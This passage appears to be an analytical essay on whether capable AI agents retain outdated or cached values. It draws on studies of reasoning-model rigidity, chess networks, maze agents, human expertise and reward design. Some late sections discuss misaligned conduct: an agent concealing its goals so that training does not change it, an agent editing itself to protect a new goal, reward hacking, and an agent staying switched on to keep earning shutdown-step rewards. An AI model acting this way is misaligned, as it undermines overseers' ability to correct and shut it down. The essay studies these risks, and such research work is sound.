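Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, mostly found that models that reason at length are more rigid, whereas strong chess players often improve on their first idea when they have more time. They changed a condition in competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles so that the standard solution no longer applied. In the classic Fibonacci puzzle, for example, the solver works out how a population grows from a pair of rabbits that keeps breeding. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted them as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual sequence.

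The researchers compared models with and without long reasoning. To exclude cases in which a model had misread the problem, they kept only responses whose early part reflected the changed conditions. Among these responses to the altered puzzles, the largest Qwen3 model was right 74 percent of the time without long reasoning and 38 percent with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 66 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Long reasoning usually lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems too.

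Whether long reasoning did harm depended on the problem. When Jang and colleagues cut off a Qwen3 model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy rose from 30 to 51 percent on altered problems from one competition but fell from 73 to 29 percent on the original problems. The model needed long reasoning to carry out the standard solutions, but on altered problems long reasoning tended to lead it back to them. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the text increasingly resembled the original solution as it went on. So a system can deliberate for a long time without recomputing anything, if it uses the time to work out a stored solution in more detail. However, the researchers deliberately gave many altered puzzles very simple solutions, which favours a model that stops early.

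*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) copied the human design more closely but is much less informative. It tested three models for a mental set, the tendency to persist with a strategy that used to work. The models were given sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the two 7s and add 5 and 9. In some conditions they first saw sums without this shortcut. Those earlier sums mostly raised accuracy and didn't change the number of steps the models took, which is not what a mental set would produce.

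The study had only six sums of each kind, and three of the twelve printed answers are wrong. The answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, for instance, is 16, but the list gives 15. If the researchers scored the models against this list, a perfect model would have been marked right on four of the six shortcut sums and five of the six others. No model scored higher than that in any condition, so some of them may have made no mistakes.

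### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested whether models find tricks where there are none. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays a night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers made 30 such pairs, gave them to nine models ten times each, and gave each of 100 adults a few of the riddles.

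| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 91 percent of the time. To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of the real riddles and asked it to recite the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is unusually direct evidence that the same stored material produces both the success and the rigidity.

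All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the test measures something like the first move a chess player thinks of. With longer reasoning, the models might have noticed the missing trick, but the altered rabbit puzzle shows that they might also have explained it away.

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the two largest drops in accuracy from real to altered riddles, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest and read most of the altered riddles literally. Newer models didn't always do better, though, since Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, had the other large drop. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so the percentages in this section may not reflect the current state of the field. Gemini's improvement suggests that some of the failures can disappear within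 a generation or two.

### Skill notes for a changed game

The riddles test what models stored in training. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from practice, using new video games that the researchers built. In one game, the player has to survive on a platform as its tiles fall away. A model played five episodes, used the results to write itself notes on how to play, and played again with the notes, repeating this for ten rounds. The researchers then tested each model's best notes on three changed versions of the game, without letting the model revise them.

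The scores below are shares of the maximum survival time. The last three columns give the change in score relative to playing the same version without notes.

| Model | Original, no notes | Original, best notes | Tiles fall in a different order | Tiles fall in clusters | Falling tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.79 | +175% | −72% | +6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.31 | 0.93 | −45% | −76% | −21% |
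| GPT-5.5 | 0.42 | 0.96 | +57% | +79% | +6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.23 | 0.93 | +166% | −36% | +12% |

Lin and colleagues emphasize that notes with larger gains on the original game could transfer worse. GPT-5.5's notes produced the smallest gain on the original game but were the only ones to help on all three changed versions. Claude Opus 4.7's notes tripled its score on the original and lowered it on every changed version. The results differed because the notes gave different advice. Notes by Gemini and the two Claude models favoured staying on a safe tile, which works when tiles fall one at a time but is disastrous when several neighbouring tiles fall together. GPT-5.5's notes recommended moving briefly and then reassessing.

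The pattern is weaker than it first appears. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest percentage gain on the original game, yet its notes transferred better than those of Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 gained the least partly because it started with the highest score, and it also finished with the highest. So the notes that produced the best play on the original game also transferred best, and the size of the gain doesn't seem to have made notes rigid. Each score also averages only a few episodes, and choosing the best of ten rounds inflates the results on the original game.

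In the second game the researchers tested this way, two copies of a model worked together to fill delivery orders. All four models' notes helped on all three changed versions, which only moved the workbenches and items around. Advice such as checking what the teammate is carrying still applied, and the surface changes did little harm, as with the bridge experts.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

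Game-playing systems can also search, and a neural network may do some of this search internally rather than relying only on stored evaluations. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with explicit look-ahead search. The network can also play alone, taking in a position and producing a preference for each legal move in a single pass, without trying any moves out.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that the network looks ahead when it chooses a move. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. The network keeps separate internal information for each square, so they could replace the information for one square with what the network computes for a slightly different position, and see whether its choice changed. The square where the player's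 second move would land was unusually important. In one example, disturbing it cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could also predict that second move 92 percent of the time.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, although those of the furthest moves were faint. The network also seemed to represent alternative lines, because disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose the other. How far it looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position. Both studies used puzzles with one clearly best line, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

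Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers, or successive stages. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Using the methods of Jenner and colleagues, they found that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. But 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

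To test whether this preference was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Protecting the king matters only because it helps to win, so the preference resembles a cached instrumental value that the network applies even when doing so loses the game. The network had the information needed to correct the preference, because it also estimates who is winning, and in 97 percent of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose.

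The candidate masters who missed the shorter checkmate had seldom looked at the relevant squares, whereas this network had found the winning move and then discarded it. When the researchers also let the program use its explicit search, it recovered the winning moves if it searched enough, so more recomputation did correct the stored preference here. Puzzles collect the unusual positions in which safe play fails, but the preference is useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped just before the last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268.

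### Goals left over from earlier training

The chess network always tries to win, and the models in the other tests always try to answer or survive. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained many of them on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including combinations it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

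The agents' choices were mostly consistent. A single score for each object, estimated from some of an agent's choices, predicted its preference in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. An agent's first goal still affected its scores after it learned a second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent that had learned only the red cross.

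An old goal could also keep a new one from forming. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model explains this:

value of an object = value of its colour + value of its shape

Suppose that training raises the values of the goal object's color and shape equally until they add up to 2. Training on a red diamond makes red worth 1 and diamonds worth 1. If the agent is then trained on a red cross, the cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to crosses. Diamonds stay at 1. Offered a black diamond and a black cross, the agent would choose the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

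Diamonds keep their value in this example because the agent never encounters one during the second stage. The shopper's stale preference for her supermarket faded because she kept going there and being disappointed, but an agent that never tries its old goal again gets no such correction. In the full model, training with a second, unrewarded object in the maze tends to lower the value of that object's features. Old goals should therefore fade faster if agents have to choose between the old and new objects and only the new one is rewarded.

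The full model predicted the agents' choices much better than a version based only on the latest stage of training, which confirms that the earlier stage also affected those choices. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order of the goals mattered little for most choices.

The experiment differs from a devaluation test because reaching the wrong object in the final mazes carried no penalty, so the agent had no reason to give up its old preference there. The first goal had also been rewarded in itself and had never been a step toward the second, which makes it a leftover terminal goal, not a cached instrumental value. Brown and Young used one small type of network, simple mazes and a single training run for each agent. They didn't compare agents of different ability, so their results can't show whether a more capable agent would keep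 an old goal longer or give it up sooner.

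## From expert skill to the goals of AI agents

For now, predictions about whether AI agents will shed outdated values as they improve have to rest on what researchers know about human skill and about how developers train AI systems. Two plausible arguments lead to opposite conclusions.

### Why capable agents might hold on

One argument predicts that cached instrumental values deepen as agents improve:

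1. People become competent largely by storing judgments.
2. Some of these judgments are values, which record how good something is.
3. Stored values outlast the reasons for them.
4. Training stores judgments in AI systems in a similar way, so a more capable agent will have more outdated values and hold them more firmly.

The evidence for step 1 is good but mixed. After five seconds with a position, better chess players judge more accurately who is winning. But people who practised four-in-a-row improved by looking further ahead and overlooking less, while their stored evaluations did not improve.

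Step 2 has less support than the amount of research on experts suggests. A quick verdict on a chess position is a value, but most of what researchers have shown experts to store is patterns and methods. Recall tests show that chess masters know patterns. A physicist's schema includes a method for finding an acceleration, but no judgment that acceleration is valuable. An agent could therefore store many patterns and methods but few values.

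The human evidence is most divided on step 3. Morris found that people keep setting goals they know are no longer rewarded, but in de Wit's five experiments, longer practice didn't make people ignore that a reward had lost its value. The argument also depends on rigidity increasing with competence, but a familiar solution misled the strongest of the chess players least. The tax accountants did become more rigid with years of practice, but years of practice aren't the same as skill.

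Studies of people can't establish step 4. The closest evidence from AI is that the better a language model had memorized a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version, though Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the altered riddles literally. Thinking also takes time, which gives AI agents, like people, some reason to store judgments.

### Why capable agents might let go

The opposing argument starts from planning, and the human evidence for it is also mixed:

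1. *More capable agents plan better, so they recompute more.* Strong chess players do look further ahead, and they choose slightly better when to think. But they still need stored values to judge the positions where their search stops, so more planning can mean more use of stored values.
2. *An agent that recomputes notices sooner when a means no longer serves its end.* Most of the grandmasters who had rejected a plan saw when it worked again, and cardiologists dropped a dangerous heart-rhythm drug faster than primary care physicians did. But people check only what they think to check, like the candidate masters whose eyes stayed on the checkmate they had already found.
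3. *An agent that notices can edit its own habits.* People can't simply delete a habit, and in Hardwick's experiment they went on preparing the old response. An AI agent that keeps written notes could simply delete one, and an agent with access to its own training could retrain itself. But Leela's chess network found winning moves and then discarded them, so a system can contain the right answer and still not act on it.

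Step 3 also assumes that the agent would want to make the change. An agent has a reason to correct the value it has stored for something if it still wants that thing as a means to something else. If it has come to want the thing for its own sake, recomputing the value gives it no reason to stop wanting it, and it might use its skill at editing itself to protect its new goal.

### Stale habits and real ends

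Van Roy (2025) points out in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, that a chess player cares about protecting the queen only so far as it helps to win. Suppose the rules changed so that the first player to lose the queen wins. A master would probably still move her queen out of danger a few times, and be annoyed with herself each time. Someone who valued the queen for its own sake would save it and lose the game without regret.

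Nearly all the evidence about experts concerns people like the master, who would regard saving the queen as a mistake. The bridge players still wanted to win, the accountants wanted to apply the law correctly, and the physicians presumably wanted their patients to live. These studies can show how long an outdated means survives while the goal stays the same. To predict lasting new goals, the first argument also has to show that a means can become a goal. The second argument has to show that this seldom happens, or that it happens less in agents that plan well.

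### Allport's sailor and the objections to him

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that means turn into ends in people all the time. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. He held that a motive grows out of an earlier one but then no longer depends on it, as a full-grown tree no longer lives on its seed. He called this functional autonomy.

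His examples come mostly from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor keeps hoarding after he becomes rich. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears what the neighbours will say, but she comes to love the child and stands by it even if it becomes a criminal.

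Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full, and factory workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the pace after it ended. A stale habit would persist in the same way, so these results don't show that a means had become an end. The sailor is a better example, because he misses the sea when nothing around him prompts the old routine. But Allport chose cases in which a means had become an end and didn't count the others, such as the many people who do a job for forty years and never miss it.

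The psychologist William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had raised a sharper objection. If practised skills become motives, the most perfected skills should motivate people most, yet people normally walk and get dressed for some other purpose. Allport thought this objection required a change to the theory, and he conceded that only a skill that is still developing acts as a motive. A learner is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic it only serves other purposes. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever perfects them.

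That concession means Allport gives less support to the idea that well-practised values become ends in themselves. On his revised account, a completely automatic routine is unlikely to become one. If the account carried over to AI agents, the more likely candidates would be open-ended activities that an agent can never finish, such as gathering knowledge or resources.

Another explanation, proposed in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, is that a habit that outlasts its original goal has probably become attached to a different one. The banker may miss the freedom or the company, and if he could get these elsewhere, he might stop longing for the sea. Allport's later definition fits both accounts because, according to Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), it requires only that the tensions behind the new motive differ in kind from those behind the old one.

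In *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley define intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do an activity for its own sake, by how much the activity and its goal overlap. On that definition, an activity can be more or less of an end in itself, so a stored value could be partly a means and partly an end.

### A reward function with a few means mixed in

An AI agent might come to value a means as an end without any practice, because its developers could give it that value by accident. Marklund and colleagues show this in an example with only three situations. The agent's reward function scores it at every step, and the agent tries to get the highest average score. They don't specify two of the numbers, for which the table uses 100 and 1 in 100.

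| Situation | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works 1 time in 100 |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or move on to the end |
| End | 100 | Only return to the common state |

An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It therefore earns

(−1 + 100) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.97 per step

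This is the best possible result. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the developers give the agent 5 for each step it spends at the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Under this modified reward, going round the loop earns (5 + 100) ÷ 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent stays there forever and gets the lowest possible true reward. Any reward for the means above about 0.99 would have this effect.

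Marklund and colleagues express the size of the mistake as a mixture:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Value here also includes the rewards that a situation leads to, and β is the share of value in the mixture. The value of the means is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the end is one step away. A β of only 3 percent is enough to trap the agent, because the means then gets a reward of about 1.9 and going round the loop gives about 1.0 per step.

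The trap depends on the end being rare as well as valuable. If the end were worth 20 and the agent needed an average of 15 tries to leave the common state, a bonus of a twentieth would make the means worth 1. Going round the loop would earn 21 ÷ 17, or about 1.24, so the agent would still go on to the end.

Developers can make this mistake without setting any numbers. They often train a reward function on people's choices between two short records of behaviour, and people naturally prefer the one that ends closer to something good. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, but the training method assumes they are judging only the reward within each record, the method learns value instead of reward, apart from a constant. In the three-situation example, the learned reward would be about 97 for the means and about 99 for the end, so the agent would have almost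 no reason to leave the means.

Something similar has happened with rewards that people wrote by hand. Marklund and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The treatment includes having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so a therapist rewarded for each short success might never move on to the longer ones. Likewise, if people want an agent to shut itself down and reward it for steps toward shutdown, it may earn most by staying on and repeating those steps.

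Better planning doesn't help here, because staying at the means is the best policy under the mistaken reward. An agent too weak to work that out might do better by happening to reach the end. Recomputation can correct a cached value that no longer matches the reward, but it can't reveal an error in the reward itself.

Developers can avoid the trap if they know how to reward progress. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, an agent that gains 5 on reaching the means has to lose 5 on leaving it, so it gains nothing by staying or by leaving and returning. Marklund and colleagues note that their main theorem covers only the three-situation example and that real reward functions probably won't be mixed so neatly. They still expect the problem to occur more widely.

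Their result is about an agent that maximizes its reward function. Developers train a system with a reward function, but the trained system may pursue something else.

### One goal or many learned drives

People who study AI alignment have argued about whether training tends to produce a single goal or a collection of drives. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent that uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal. Supporters of shard theory think training builds up many drives, each active in certain circumstances. Both sides make their case in the forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* and the long exchange that follows it.

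The post grants that rules of thumb are often faster than working everything out and, in a narrow environment, just as good. But suppose training keeps moving the agent between very different environments and corrects it whenever it scores badly. Any substitute for the scoring rule will eventually lead to a bad score somewhere, so correction stops only once the agent pursues the rule itself. In some environments the agent will also have so few resources that spending any on another goal means failure, so training should remove other goals too.

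In reply to a critic, the writer added a more specific version of the argument. An agent has too little memory to store a rule of thumb for every situation, so it must be able to produce new ones. Whatever produces them must also be able to overrule old ones that have stopped working. This resembles the argument that capable agents shed outdated values, but here the pressure comes from training as well as from the agent's own planning.

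The critic replies that training can only react to what the agent does. An agent that wanted something else, but understood that training would change it if it showed this, could score just as well. It might learn the exact scoring rule as a fact about the world without adopting it as a goal. The critic also sees no reason why a general planner must serve one master goal, since many drives could use the same planner in turn. People seem to work this way. Evolution selected for having descendants, but people make plans to pursue all sorts of goals.

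The writer answers that an agent wouldn't suddenly become clever enough to resist training, so training would have time to bring its goals closer to the scoring rule. But the writer concedes that this process could stop halfway, as it did with humans, and that the resulting goals would probably still be imperfect.

The critic has the stronger case about what agents will want. Varied training can remove a stored value only if the value leads to a bad score in some environment the agent meets. A preference for standing still on a safe tile would disappear once training included games in which several tiles fall together. A liking for resources, or for staying switched on, would seldom lower the agent's score, because these help with almost any task. The post even predicts that training will strengthen the drive to gather resources, though only as a means to other goals. So varied training is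 probably least able to remove the cached values that would worry people most.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written to accompany the scenario AI 2027, considers what an AI system that can do the work of a human research engineer would want. One possibility is that it would want something that merely correlated with reward during training. For example, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network walked past it toward the corner. Kokotajlo also suggests that generally useful things, such as knowledge and resources, could become goals in themselves in this way. A counterargument is that the goals the developers intended would also correlate with reward, so the system might learn those instead.

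Kokotajlo and two colleagues guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently. Several kinds could be prominent at once, so one person's estimates can add up to more than 100 percent.

| What would feature prominently | Kokotajlo | First colleague | Second colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the developers' written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
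| Substitutes for reward, or generally useful things | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |

These are guesses, and the three forecasters disagree widely about reward even though they imagined the same system. They agree most about the last row. If they are right about it, an agent could seem to have given up an old value but still act on it in situations its testers never tried. For example, Brown and Young retrained maze agents to pursue a red cross instead of a blue diamond. Anyone who tested those agents only with crosses would have thought they no longer pursued diamonds.
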